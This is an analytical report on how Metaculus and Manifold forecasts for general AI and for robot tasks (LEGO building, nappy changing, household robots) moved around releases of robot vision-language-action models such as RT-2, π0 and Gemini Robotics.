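News about chatbots also moves the forecast. In the independent case with r = 0.5, raising the probability of passing the Turing test from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 4 points to P, compared with 6.5 from the robot news. Subtracting the movement of the weak general-AI question should remove some of this effect, but the two questions differ in more than the model-car requirement. The weak question has an easier Turing test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model much better at programming could move the general-AI question and barely affect the weak one, and the subtraction would then wrongly attribute the difference to robots.

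### Which test comes last

The usual view is that the robotics test will be the last of the four to be passed. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of prediction markets with figures from February 2025, identifies robotics and programming as the two tests furthest from completion. It had little evidence on programming. GPT-4 had scored 22% on APPS, and few of the best models had published results there. However, OpenAI's o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 22.4% for GPT-4. The survey therefore estimates that o3 would get more than half of the APPS problems right, and it concludes that robotics is "probably the limiting factor", unless APPS contains too many errors.

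That condition could matter because if more than a tenth of the interview-level problems had faulty answers, even a perfect programmer would score below 90%. The exam requirement was closer to being met in early 2025, when GPT-4o averaged 88.7% on MMLU, 1.3 points below the required average. Models have since become far better at both exams and interview-level programming, so neither should hold a system back in late 2026. Someone still has to run the old benchmarks on the right system, or its developers have to state credibly that it would pass.

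Apart from the robotics requirement, the Turing test is the one most likely to be met last. It is hard to say when it might be passed, because someone must organise an event in which people spend two hours trying to expose the machine, and no benchmark score can substitute for that. Companies also train their chatbots in ways that make them easy to identify. For example, a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and get a polite refusal that few people would write. A developer could train a version that imitates a person more closely, but has little commercial reason to do so. The Turing test could therefore be the last requirement met even if AI systems had long been able to pass it.

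Older forecasts also suggest that people did not see the car as the only obstacle. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with a very similar question, which kept the Turing test, the exams and APPS but replaced the car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports a median date of 2060 from superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, and 2046 from experts. When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus community prediction for the version with the car was 2040. If everyone had seen the car as the main obstacle, removing it should have produced earlier dates. The superforecasters' date was 20 years later, so they must have expected the other tests to take a long time. However, the tournament's forecasters were not the same people as Metaculus's members, and they answered before ChatGPT came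 out. Their question would also have been a better comparison than the weak general-AI question, but its forecasts ended nine months before RT-2.

Whether robotics stays last depends partly on what is holding robots back. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation about self-sufficient AI, one participant leans towards poor cognition as the bigger bottleneck, as they think it was for self-driving cars, but says the problem could instead be hardware, such as thumbs without enough dexterity or too little sense of touch. If cognition is the problem, general progress in AI should also help robots build the Ferrari sooner, and the four tests will tend to be passed around the same time. If the problem is the hands, robots might not build the car until years after the other three tests are passed, and a VLA release that improved only the software should bring that date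 forward less than a new hand would.

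## How the general-AI date moved around the releases

On 22 February 2025, eighteen days before Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics, the community prediction on the general-AI question was 4 April 2030. The predicted date then moved more than three years further into the future and came back. In early December 2026, it was 15 April 2030. The largest change in the question's history was over before RT-2 came out.

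### The fall of 2022 and 2023

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a general-AI median of October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. The article is undated, but it mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted the article on 18 July. The October 2031 median therefore comes from the four and a half months before RT-2.

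*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports an intermediate forecast of 2040, as of 31 October 2022. If The Decoder's earlier figure is right, about 17 years of the 26-year drop in the forecast date had already happened by then, a month before ChatGPT came out. VLAs cannot have caused that part of the drop, because Google DeepMind had not yet introduced a model under that name.

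The forecast date for the weak general-AI question moved nearly 17 years earlier over the same twelve months, from October 2042 to January 2026. That question has no robotics test, so better robots can't explain the change either. The Decoder wrote that recent advances, especially in language models, were probably the reason.

The date on the weak question seems to have fallen fastest in spring 2022. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum post with comments from 12 April, reports a drop from 2042 to 2036. The post refers only to "AGI", but 2042 matches The Decoder's earlier date for the weak question. A week later, New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) relayed the blogger Scott Alexander's report that the weak question's date had reached 2033. An update in the headline gives 2029.

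Observers at the time disagreed about the cause. The post credits several new papers, and one commenter suspected PaLM, a large language model that Google had just announced. Another commenter noticed that 60 people had joined the question within a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by about a fifth, and wondered whether they were thoughtful or just alarmed. A third person counted an increase from 284 to 354 forecasters in a month. If those 70 newcomers had made the 70 newest forecasts, they would have had about 87% of the weight under the formula Metaculus describes today. The median could then have fallen by years even if no existing forecaster had changed their prediction.

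One member gave a substantive reason for moving their forecast from 2034 to 2026 when DeepMind showed Gato in May 2022. They had doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system that could handle both language tests and a video game, and Gato did both. Gato also controlled a robot arm, which makes it a forerunner of RT-2, but the member was reacting to its language and game-playing abilities.

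Members who tried to predict the fall did badly. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked them to guess the date that the site's top forecasters would give for artificial general intelligence on 1 July 2022. When forecasting closed that April, the median guess was May 2035. The answer turned out to be June 2030. (This question opened five weeks before the general-AI question did, so it must have relied on some other definition.)

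The best discussion of the general-AI question is in the comments on Chris_Leong's 2023 post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Gabe M fitted a straight line to the question's history and found that the predicted date had fallen by 5.5 years per calendar year, or by 16 years per year using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards. gwern pointed out that the date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then turned around in about December, before any of the famous models of 2022 had appeared. dsj thought the data were too noisy to pick out a month, and saw one steep drop in early 2022 with little change afterwards.

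If the median had kept following Gabe M's steeper line, on 31 October 2023 it would have predicted general AI for that same day. Instead it levelled off, and in December 2024 it was 1 January 2032. The trend before RT-2 is therefore a poor baseline, because compared with a forecast date that moved 16 years earlier each year, RT-2 would appear to have postponed general AI by decades.

### Fourteen readings

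Most of the later readings come from stored copies of Metaculus pages. Three of the best dated are on Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI that keeps copies of the pages it cites. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question* are copies of the general-AI page from 26 February and 15 March 2026, and the forecast chart in each ends one day before the copy's date. The third is a list from 20 March that includes both the general-AI question and the weak question. For the end of October 2025, the medians for both questions appear on the page of the weak question, which Anthony (2020) opened as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and*. The newest items in that page's news column are from 29 October.

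Three other entries need more caution:

- The reading from about June 2025 comes from the sidebar of the question about top forecasters. A search index gives 26 June for it, although the copy's label is from November. June is more likely, because the weak date in the sidebar is 3 February 2027 and by November it was nine months later. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* also gives 2033 and 2027 as the two medians in July 2025.
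- The Metaculus listing with a label of 26 October 2026 must be later than 15 May 2026, because it includes the result of a question about Italian gas storage on that day. The number of comments on the general-AI question was 650 in March, 670 in the listing and 686 in December. At a steady rate of commenting, that would put the listing in August, but the site's menu features the US midterms, which favours the autumn.
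- The weak median of 14 October 2026 is the least secure figure. It apparently comes from a copy made on 2 March 2025, but the surviving text of that page has the October 2025 figures instead. The 42-month gap that depends on it is provisional.

| Date of reading | General-AI median (quartiles) | Weak median (quartiles) | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring or summer 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 | About 176 | The Decoder |
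| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 | About 144 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | About mid-2025 | About 95 | Chris_Leong |
| March to July 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 | 69 | The Decoder |
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) | No reading | | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | 14 October 2026, provisional | 42 | Metaculus, general-AI date only |
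| About June 2025 | July 2033 | 3 February 2027 | 77 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | 17 October 2027 | 68 | Anthony |
| 22 November 2025 | August 2033 | 19 November 2027 | 69 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | No reading | | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | No reading | | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 11 April 2028 | 52 | Longterm Wiki |
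| Mid-May to 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 38 | Metaculus |
| By 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | No reading | | Metaculus |

From February 2025 to February 2026, when Gemini Robotics, π0.5 and π\*0.6 were released, the median date for general AI moved later by three years. That is surprising for a year in which robots improved, but the size of the change depends heavily on the starting date. Measured from 22 December 2024, the change was only 15 months. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, puts the change over the year to February 2026 at two years.

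The median date reached a low point in February 2025, after moving 21 months earlier in two months. Over the same two months, the number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to 1,499. If those 62 additional forecasters made the 62 newest forecasts, they would have held about 56% of the weight in the median, so a modest number of newcomers who expected general AI sooner could have produced the shift.

The weak question's lower quartile in the 2026 listing is also odd. It is 23 September 2026, so if the October label is right, members as a group gave at least a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some of this may come from forecasts that members haven't updated. Members may also think that a qualifying system already exists and that Metaculus will resolve the question to a past date.

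### The readings nearest each release

A usable window needs one reading from the four weeks before a release and another from two to eight weeks after it. Only π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 could have both readings, and at most one of them does, because the 2026 listing would need a different date for each release.

| Release | Last reading before | First reading after | Change in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
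| RT-2, 28 July 2023 | 10 days to 4½ months before | 17 months after | 3 months later |
| π0 announcement, 31 October 2024 | More than 15 months before | 7 weeks after | 3 months later |
| π0 weights and code, 4 February 2025 | 6 weeks before | 18 days after | 21 months earlier |
| Gemini Robotics, 12 March 2025 | 18 days before | About 15 weeks after | 39 months later |
| π0.5, 22 April 2025 | 8 weeks before | About 9 weeks after | 39 months later |
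| Gemini Robotics 1.5, 25 September 2025 | About 13 weeks before | About 5 weeks after | 1 month earlier |
| π\*0.6, 17 November 2025 | Under 3 weeks before | 5 days after | 2 months later |
| π0.7, 16 April 2026 | 27 days before | 4 to 27 weeks after | 21 months earlier |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, 10 November 2026 | 15 days before, or more | Up to 26 days after | 7 months earlier |

The median's movement around RT-2 and the π0 announcement effectively can't be measured, because the same two readings cover both releases and are at least 17 months apart. The median went from October 2031 to January 2032, but it could have risen and fallen several times in between. A forecast date tends to slip as time passes without the event, so such a small change over that period suggests that members saw some good news, but there is no way to tell what it was.

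The general-AI date moved 21 months earlier in the window around the public release of π0's weights, but forecasters were probably reacting more to two new reasoning models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, two days before the first reading in the window, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Both are likelier to have impressed a general audience than downloadable weights for a robot that had been on video since October. The date had also moved later again by June, after the releases of Gemini Robotics and π0.5, which is hard to explain if forecasters had taken π0 as a sign that robots were close.

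The change after Gemini Robotics is even larger, and in the unexpected direction. The general-AI median moved 39 months later while the weak median moved about 4 months later, so the difference-in-differences formula gives an effect of plus 35 months. Taken literally, this means the launch convinced people that a capable robot was about three years further off than they had thought, but nobody seems to have believed that.

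The passage of time explains only a small part of the shift in the median date. The February forecast gave a 25% chance to dates before 10 October 2026. If that chance was spread evenly, about 5 of the 25 percentage points fell in the four months up to late June. Removing those months moves the median to roughly the 52.6th percentile of the old forecast. That is four to ten months later than the old median, depending on how quickly probability accumulates after it.

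A change in who was forecasting could explain more. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February and about 1,800 by the end of October. The roughly 300 newcomers would hold nearly all the weight if their forecasts were also the newest. Metaculus also announced changes to automatic withdrawal on 18 June, eight days before the probable date of the June reading. If those changes removed old forecasts with early dates, the median would have jumped without anyone changing their forecast. Either explanation is much better than the release of a robot model, though there is no direct evidence for either.

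Another possible change to the question would have had the opposite effect. In February 2025, its range ran to the end of 2199, with 1.7% of the probability beyond that. A year later, the axis on Longterm Wiki's copy ended in 2079. If Metaculus shortened the range of permitted answers and not just the chart, removing the latest dates should have pulled the median earlier.

The readings on either side of π\*0.6 are the closest pair, about three weeks apart, and each covers both questions. The general-AI median moved two months later and the weak median one month later, so there was no visible jump. Five days was probably too short for a jump to appear, because the median of a question with 1,800 forecasters moves slowly. By 26 February the general-AI median was four months earlier than in November.

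The forecast date then moved seven months earlier in 17 days, from April 2033 on 26 February to September 2032 on 15 March. None of the releases listed above happened in that period. That period is the closest thing in the record to a placebo test, and it shows that a seven-month change over a few weeks is not remarkable on this question.

The median also moved about seven months around the release of Gemini Robotics 2.5, from 8 November 2030 back to 15 April 2030. This window could be the best of them if the dates on the two copies are roughly right. On 10 November 2026, the day Google DeepMind introduced the model, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project wrote in a blog post that an intelligence explosion in 2027 looked likely after all. Members added the post to the question's list of factors and marked it as hastening general AI. No median for the weak general-AI question survives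 from after that day, so its change can't be subtracted from the seven months.

Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, isn't in the table because the listing with the uncertain date could be from before or after the release. The same uncertainty affects π0.7, whose window might be eight weeks long, or seven months long with a second major release in it.

### Did robot news narrow the gap?

The gap between the two medians shrank from 77 months in June 2025 to 38 months in the 2026 listing. Most of this narrowing reversed a widening in spring 2025, since the gap had been about 42 months before Gemini Robotics was released. The narrowing therefore may not mean that members had become more confident about robots.

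Between June and November 2025, the general-AI date hardly moved. The gap between it and the weak-AI date shrank by eight months because the weak-AI date slipped by more than nine months, which is not evidence about robots. Up to half of that slip may be time drift, since nearly five months had passed without a qualifying system.

The next four months are the strongest evidence in favour of a robotics effect. From 22 November 2025 to 20 March 2026, the general-AI date moved a year earlier while the weak date moved nearly five months later, so the gap fell from 69 months to 52. General enthusiasm about AI should have brought both dates forward, so something apparently made members more hopeful about the harder question alone. The difference remains when the changes are compared as percentages, because the wait on the weak question stayed at around 24 months while the wait on the general-AI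 question fell from 93 months to 77.

Progress in programming, rather than the model car, may have moved the general-AI date. That date depends partly on a programming test, so members who watched language models get better at writing software that winter had a reason to move it and leave the other date alone. The timing doesn't favour a robotics explanation either. At least seven months of the twelve-month shift came after 26 February, when π\*0.6 was more than three months old and π0.7 was still a month away. A reaction to π\*0.6 is possible, but it would have been very late.

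The gap could narrow because the weak question requires the winning system to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a company with an excellent language model has little reason to make it learn an old Atari game. The member who reacted to Gato in 2022 had this doubt. If members think the technology is ready and are waiting for somebody to run the tests, the weak date will keep slipping however good the models get, and it will no longer be much use as a measure of general AI news.

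From March 2026 to the listing later that year, the gap shrank by another 14 months, but a robotics effect doesn't seem necessary to explain this. The weak date moved about 7 months earlier, which was 29% of the 25 months that members had expected to wait. The same percentage of the general-AI question's 77-month wait is about 23 months, and its date moved 21 months earlier. If general progress shortens both waits by the same proportion, it accounts for the whole change without any effect from π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2. The full 14 months remain unexplained if general progress instead moves both dates by the same number of months. The proportional assumption seems more sensible for two dates so far apart, but the record doesn't show which is right.

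Members were seeing progress outside robotics in those months. The median forecast for the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, rose from 91.4 in Longterm Wiki's March copy to 96.5 in Metaculus's later listing.

The quartiles also suggest that robots were not the main worry. If they had been, the late dates should have changed most in proportion, because members who doubted the hardware would have put their probability there. Instead, if the listing's October label is correct, the waits to the lower quartile, median and upper quartile all roughly halved in the year from the end of October 2025. The wait to the lower quartile fell from 35 months to 17, the wait to the median from 92 to 48, and the wait to the upper quartile from 236 to 120. The passing of a year accounts for some of this, particularly at the lower quartile.

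Different people also answer the two questions, and a third question shows how much that could matter. In the 2026 listing, the median forecast for the time between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak median gives a superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI that can build a model car. Christopher King noticed the same problem in 2023 in the comments on Chris_Leong's post, when the median was 42.6 months and the weak and general AI dates were about eight years apart. Another commenter replied that the criteria differ.

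That reply might be correct, since members could believe that a superintelligence will exist for some months before anyone has it assemble a Ferrari, and medians don't add up exactly. But the superintelligence question had 357 forecasters and the general-AI question had about 1,900, and the simplest explanation is that the smaller group expects faster progress. The mismatch has shrunk from 32.8 months against a gap of 68 at the end of October 2025 to 28.1 against 38 in the later listing. Either a change in who was forecasting or a change of opinion about robots could have narrowed the gap.

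Metaculus lets members attach "key factors" to a question and vote on them. The December 2026 copy of the general-AI page shows about a dozen, none of which mentions a robot. They include long chains of agent actions, export controls on computer chips, a collapse in AI funding and a war over Taiwan.

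## Date forecasts for single manipulation and household tasks

Metaculus has several questions about when a robot will be able to do a single job. These test more directly than the general-AI question whether VLAs changed forecasters' minds, because they don't also require a system to pass exams and a Turing test. However, far fewer people answer them, and the surviving copies give at most two dated forecasts for each.

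### What a robot would have to do

The most active of these questions is Metaculus's *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?*, which had 219 forecasters in autumn 2025. The standard is a child of about five, who can follow picture instructions and press bricks together but works slowly and makes mistakes. The title alone doesn't specify whether the robot may practise on the same set first or whether a machine designed only for LEGO would count, and either condition could change the date by years.

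Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general* (2024) concerns a robot that can change an infant's nappy. The robot must do the job reliably, safely and without help, and the public must be able to buy it. Babies wriggle, and parents won't tolerate many mistakes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives Physical Intelligence's reported success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts as 95%. A robot that changed six nappies a day at that rate would fail about once every three days. A company with a working robot might also decline to sell it for this purpose because of the legal risk, which a better VLA wouldn't remove.

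VLAs are less relevant to Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023), which requires a robot the public can't distinguish from a human. Better software could make the robot's movements more natural, but its skin, face and voice would probably matter at least as much.

Metaculus also asks when someone will develop a "reliable and general household robot". Manifold has a deadline market with nearly the same wording, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st*. It requires credible public evidence that a robot able to do household chores with high reliability exists somewhere in the world. If Metaculus uses a similar rule, a working robot would be enough even if nobody could buy one.

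Metaculus' *When will "Tesla Bots" be available to US consumers?* (2021) is about a product going on sale, so a Tesla humanoid that could do very little in the house might still count. The question is useful here mainly as a contrast with the questions about skills.

### The surviving readings

The later LEGO and nappy readings and the only household-robot reading all come from the same copy of Metaculus's nappy question page. A search index dates the page 24 October 2025 and the stored copy is labelled 17 November, so the readings probably fall between those dates. An earlier copy of the page likewise has a date range, from 8 October to 22 December 2024. For the humanoid question, the labels on the older and newer Metaculus copies give only the latest possible dates for the readings.

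The second Tesla reading is probably from the second half of October 2025. It appears in the sidebar of Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024), where the newest news story is from 16 October. The Tesla mass-production question in that sidebar had 161 forecasters, one fewer than in the copy labelled 31 October.

| Question | Earlier median (quartiles) | Later median (quartiles) | Forecasters | Change in date | Expected wait |
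|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO at a kindergartner's level | Late December 2024: 18 September 2026 (June 2024 to March 2030) | October or November 2025: 30 March 2027 (April 2025 to January 2030) | 214, then 219 | 6 months later | 21 months, then about 17 |
| Nappy-changing robot on sale | October to December 2024: 11 June 2040 (May 2033 to December 2060) | October or November 2025: July 2041 | 17, then 18 | 13 months later | Roughly 15½ years both times |
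| Humanoid indistinguishable from a person | By 12 March 2025: February 2050 (January 2037 to June 2073) | By 3 November 2025: August 2056 | 63, then 66 | 6½ years later | About 25 years, then 31 |
| Tesla robots on sale to US consumers | By 31 August 2025: 13 August 2029 (August 2027 to January 2034) | Second half of October 2025: 23 May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) | 161 both times | Nearly 3 months earlier | 47 months, then 43 |
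| Reliable general household robot | No reading | October or November 2025: August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) | 53 | | Nearly 7 years |

The household forecast implies a roughly 30% chance that somebody develops such a robot before 2030. Its median is nine years earlier than the date for a nappy-changing robot. The gap makes sense if people expect a general household robot to handle dishes and laundry long before anyone trusts it with a baby, but it may also exist because different people answered the two questions.

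### Why the dates moved later

The LEGO, nappy and humanoid dates all moved later over a period that included the releases of Gemini Robotics and π0.5, but only the humanoid question had a clearly longer expected wait at the second reading. The LEGO date moved by six months while ten months passed, so the expected wait became about four months shorter. The nappy date moved by about as much time as had passed, so the expected wait stayed about the same. The later dates alone therefore don't show that the new robots disappointed forecasters.

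The LEGO forecast is also distorted by dates that had already passed. In late December 2024, the combined forecast's lower quartile was June 2024, which implied a 25% chance that a robot had matched a kindergartner by that June, although the question was still open. Some members had probably made a forecast years earlier and never updated it. In autumn 2025, the lower quartile was again in the past, at April 2025.

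A rough correction is to remove the probability on past dates and scale up the rest. If the probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, about 31% of it was on dates that had already passed at each reading. The corrected median is the date by which the original forecast reaches 31% plus half of the remaining 69%, or about 65.5%. That date is November 2028 for the first reading and December 2028 for the second, so by this estimate the LEGO date slipped by about one month instead of six.

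About 40% of the December 2024 forecast's probability was on dates that had passed by late October 2025. With no news, the corrected median should therefore have moved to about July 2029, but it was six or seven months earlier than that. Members seem to have become slightly more optimistic about LEGO-building robots during 2025, even though the headline date moved later. The correction could be too strong if some members think that a robot has already qualified.

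General AI news doesn't explain the optimism, because the forecast date for weak general AI moved a year later between February and October 2025, lengthening the expected wait by about a fifth, if the provisional February figure is right. Over roughly the same period, the wait for a convincing humanoid grew by a similar proportion, nearly a quarter, even though the general-AI question doesn't involve a robot. On the two questions about using hands, the LEGO wait fell by 18% and the nappy wait barely changed. This pattern is consistent with VLAs having impressed people, since the models improve what robots do with their hands and not how they look.

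The pattern is weaker when the changes are measured in months. After subtracting the weak question's twelve-month shift, the LEGO date is about six months earlier, the nappy date one month later and the humanoid date more than five years later. The three forecast dates are under two years, about 15 years and about 25 years away, so comparing percentages is probably fairer. But the windows don't match exactly, and the provisional figure affects all these differences.

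Even if the LEGO forecast really shifted, the change couldn't be attributed to one model, because several releases fell between the two readings. Physical Intelligence published π0's weights and released π0.5, and Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics, Gemini Robotics On-Device and Gemini Robotics 1.5. The first reading was also 11 weeks before the Gemini Robotics launch, longer than a reasonable limit of four weeks.

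The Tesla question comes closest to having a usable window. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 on 25 September 2025, 25 days after the date on the first copy's label and three to five weeks before the second reading. The forecast date moved nearly three months earlier while the weak general-AI date moved later. However, the question depends on when Tesla decides to sell a robot, so Tesla's plans are a likelier cause than a rival's software. The first copy could also be older than its label.

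### How few people it takes to move a date

Two members could have caused the entire change in the Tesla forecast. Metaculus gives the newest two of the 161 forecasts about 8% of the weight. If both put nearly all their probability on earlier dates, they could move the median about four months earlier, which is more than it moved.

On the nappy question, the median date moved by 13 months after one more person joined, and a single new forecaster could account for a change of that size. The newest of 18 forecasts has about 14% of the weight. If that person put almost all their probability after the dates the others considered likely, the median would move to about the 58th percentile of the others' combined forecast. This could be six or seven years later, because the earlier reading had a long tail, with 5% of the probability after 2100. A very optimistic newcomer could bring the date forward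 by more than two years.

The humanoid question gained three forecasters between readings. If they made the three newest forecasts, they had about 19% of the weight and could have moved the median by more than a decade, so they could easily account for the observed shift of six and a half years. At the earlier reading, the forecast put 13% of the probability after 2100. When forecasters disagree this much about the distant future, adding a few people can move the median date substantially.

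The LEGO question's 219 forecasters protect against this better than the nappy question's 18, but not 12 times better, because Metaculus gives much more weight to recent forecasts. The 19 most recent forecasters on the LEGO question have about half the influence. On the household-robot question, the most recent nine of 53 have just over half, as do the most recent five on the nappy question. The LEGO forecast depends mainly on about four times as many people as the nappy one.

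Those 19 may not have been recent visitors, either. Only five more people had forecast on the LEGO question by the second reading. If those five made the newest forecasts and nobody else updated, they had about 17% of the weight, and the rest belonged to people who had last forecast before Gemini Robotics and π0.5 came out. If all five were pessimistic, they could also have moved the median later by more than the observed six months.

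Combining several small questions would help only if different people answered them. Someone interested in robots is likely to forecast on the nappy, humanoid and household questions in the same visit, so one enthusiast could move all three dates. Three dates moving in the same direction is therefore weaker evidence than the same shift in three independent polls would be.

### Manifold's 5,000-piece LEGO set

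Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece* sets a much harder LEGO task. A two-legged humanoid must unbox a previously unreleased set of at least 5,000 pieces, read the printed manual and build the whole model in one continuous attempt. Nobody may operate the robot remotely or program it for that set in advance. Video from the robot's manufacturer is sufficient evidence, even though the manufacturer would benefit from a success.

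The requirement for an unreleased set prevents developers from training a robot on thousands of demonstrations of building that set. The word "continuous" is harder to interpret. The market's description puts the battery life of most humanoids at about two hours. To finish on one charge, a robot would have to place a piece every 1.4 seconds, without pausing to find pieces or turn pages. The robot would almost certainly need a power cable or a battery change, and the criteria don't specify whether either would count as an interruption.

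A copy from 25 March 2026 shows an expected date of 24 June 2034. This looks like a forecast for the mid-2030s, but the probabilities behind it are quite different:

| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% |
| 2027 | 16% |
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% |
| 2030–2034 | 18% |
| 2035–2039 | 7% |
| 2040–2044 | 6% |
| 2045–2049 | 6% |
| 2050–2100 | 6% |

The chance of success is 45% by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029, so the median is around the middle of 2029, five years before the displayed date. Manifold appears to show the mean, since weighting the midpoint of each period by its probability gives the middle of 2034, almost exactly the date on the page. The final 6% of the probability alone adds about three years to the mean. Metaculus reports medians, so comparing the two headline dates would make Manifold's traders seem far more pessimistic than they were.

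Only four people traded in this market, and they had apparently traded just 103 mana, so some of the probabilities may be little more than the market's starting values. The mid-2029 median is only about half a year later than the corrected Metaculus date for matching a kindergartner. Either these four traders were unusually optimistic, or the two crowds disagree about how hard the LEGO task is.

### The Epoch AI Robotics Series

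Metaculus added a series of robot questions called "Epoch AI Robotics" in 2026, and by 4 July it had ten questions. *Questions by exmateriae*, a list of that forecaster's questions, includes a post announcing the series alongside eight questions about robots. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, and the announcement appears below a question about the price of sulphur in June 2026, so the series probably opened that spring.

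The series covers both robots' abilities and the scale of production, which are close to the subjects of Epoch AI's own research. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed what robots could do. In April, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examined how quickly factories could produce humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms and drones, and whether the supply of components would limit production. The figures below are from early December 2026, except the one for building a personal computer, which comes from a Metaculus copy dated 13 June. The wording of that question matches the house question, so it probably belongs to the same series.

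| Question, shortened | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots build a personal computer on their own? | 13 August 2030 | 19 |
| When will general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will robots spread widely in US households before 2033? | 3.77 criteria met | 18 |
| How many robotics companies will exceed a $100 billion valuation before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |
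| What is the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| What share of high-precision reducers (gearboxes for robot joints) will Chinese firms ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25.1% | 53 |
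| Will any armed forces deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict before 2031? | 50% | 85 |

Only the computer and house questions concern a particular physical task. The household question measures adoption by counting how many of a set of criteria are met, so its 3.77 is a number of criteria, not a probability or a date. Most of the other questions depend more on investment, factories and war than on whether a VLA can handle an unfamiliar object.

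According to Rivière and Denain, no robot had attempted their computer assembly task by February 2026. The robot had to connect at least three types of cable inside a case where the other components were already in place, and the computer then had to start. Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables, but only on a computer's front panel. The battery company CATL said its humanoids fitted connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability. Working inside the case is harder because the robot has little room and can't easily see what it is doing.

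In a listing from between May and October 2026, the median date for general AI was November 2030, only three months after the median for building a computer. A computer is much simpler to assemble than the model Ferrari, but the robot that builds it must be available to buy. The computer question had 19 forecasters, against about 1,900 for general AI, so the smaller group may have been more cautious about robots.

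Sixteen forecasters expect robots to build a small house only two years after the computer, although a house is a much larger job. Rivière and Denain found that construction robots mostly handled single steps, such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying. The closest attempt they found at assembling flat-pack furniture was a Berkeley robot that positioned planks while a person drove in all the screws. The forecasters evidently either expect rapid progress from there or are assuming a very simple house.

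None of these questions can show the effect of a model released before the question opened, because there is no earlier forecast to compare against. Forecasters on the computer question cite π0.7, released on 16 April 2026, as a reason to expect an earlier date. They may well be right, but nobody can tell whether the release moved the median from 2032 to 2030 or by a few weeks. If the question opened after that release, its first forecasts already reflected the news.

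The early history of a new question wouldn't help much either. When only three people have forecast, a fourth can change the median date by years, so it may swing in the first weeks for reasons unrelated to robotics. People also tend to write questions about subjects already in the news. Questions opened just after an impressive demonstration may start with unusually optimistic forecasts, and if forecasters later become more cautious, the change could be mistaken for disappointment with the next model.

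Forecasts from larger groups in the series can also be unstable. In the week before the early December copy, the forecast on the $500 billion project moved by 9 percentage points, and the one on military four-legged robots, which had 85 forecasters, moved by 6. The latest major VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had been out for about three weeks by then.

The series is more useful for releases that came after it opened. The computer question's June reading dates from nearly seven weeks before Gemini Robotics 2. That is a little early, but better than most of the readings around the 2025 releases. A second copy from September 2026 would allow a rough before-and-after comparison.

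## Probabilities that household and humanoid robots arrive by a deadline

In autumn 2025, Metaculus's date question about a general household robot implied a roughly 30% chance that one would be developed before 2030. That November, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a deadline market with nearly the same wording, gave a probability of 53%. The 23-point gap is larger than the amount the Manifold forecast moved between January and December of that year, so a forecast from one platform can't replace missing data from the other.

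### What Manifold's household robot has to do

The market resolves YES if, before 1 January 2030, someone anywhere in the world develops a robot that meets four sets of conditions:

- It moves around a variety of homes on its own, copes with different floors and levels, and avoids obstacles such as pets.
- It completes at least five household chores.
- It adapts to a household's routines and follows specific instructions.
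- It does the chores at least as well as most people, in no more than five times the average human time, and fails at most 5% of the time.

A failure is any error that a person has to step in and fix. Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies from real homes must support the claim, and the market's creator makes the final decision. The criteria set no price limit and don't explicitly require the robot to be on sale.

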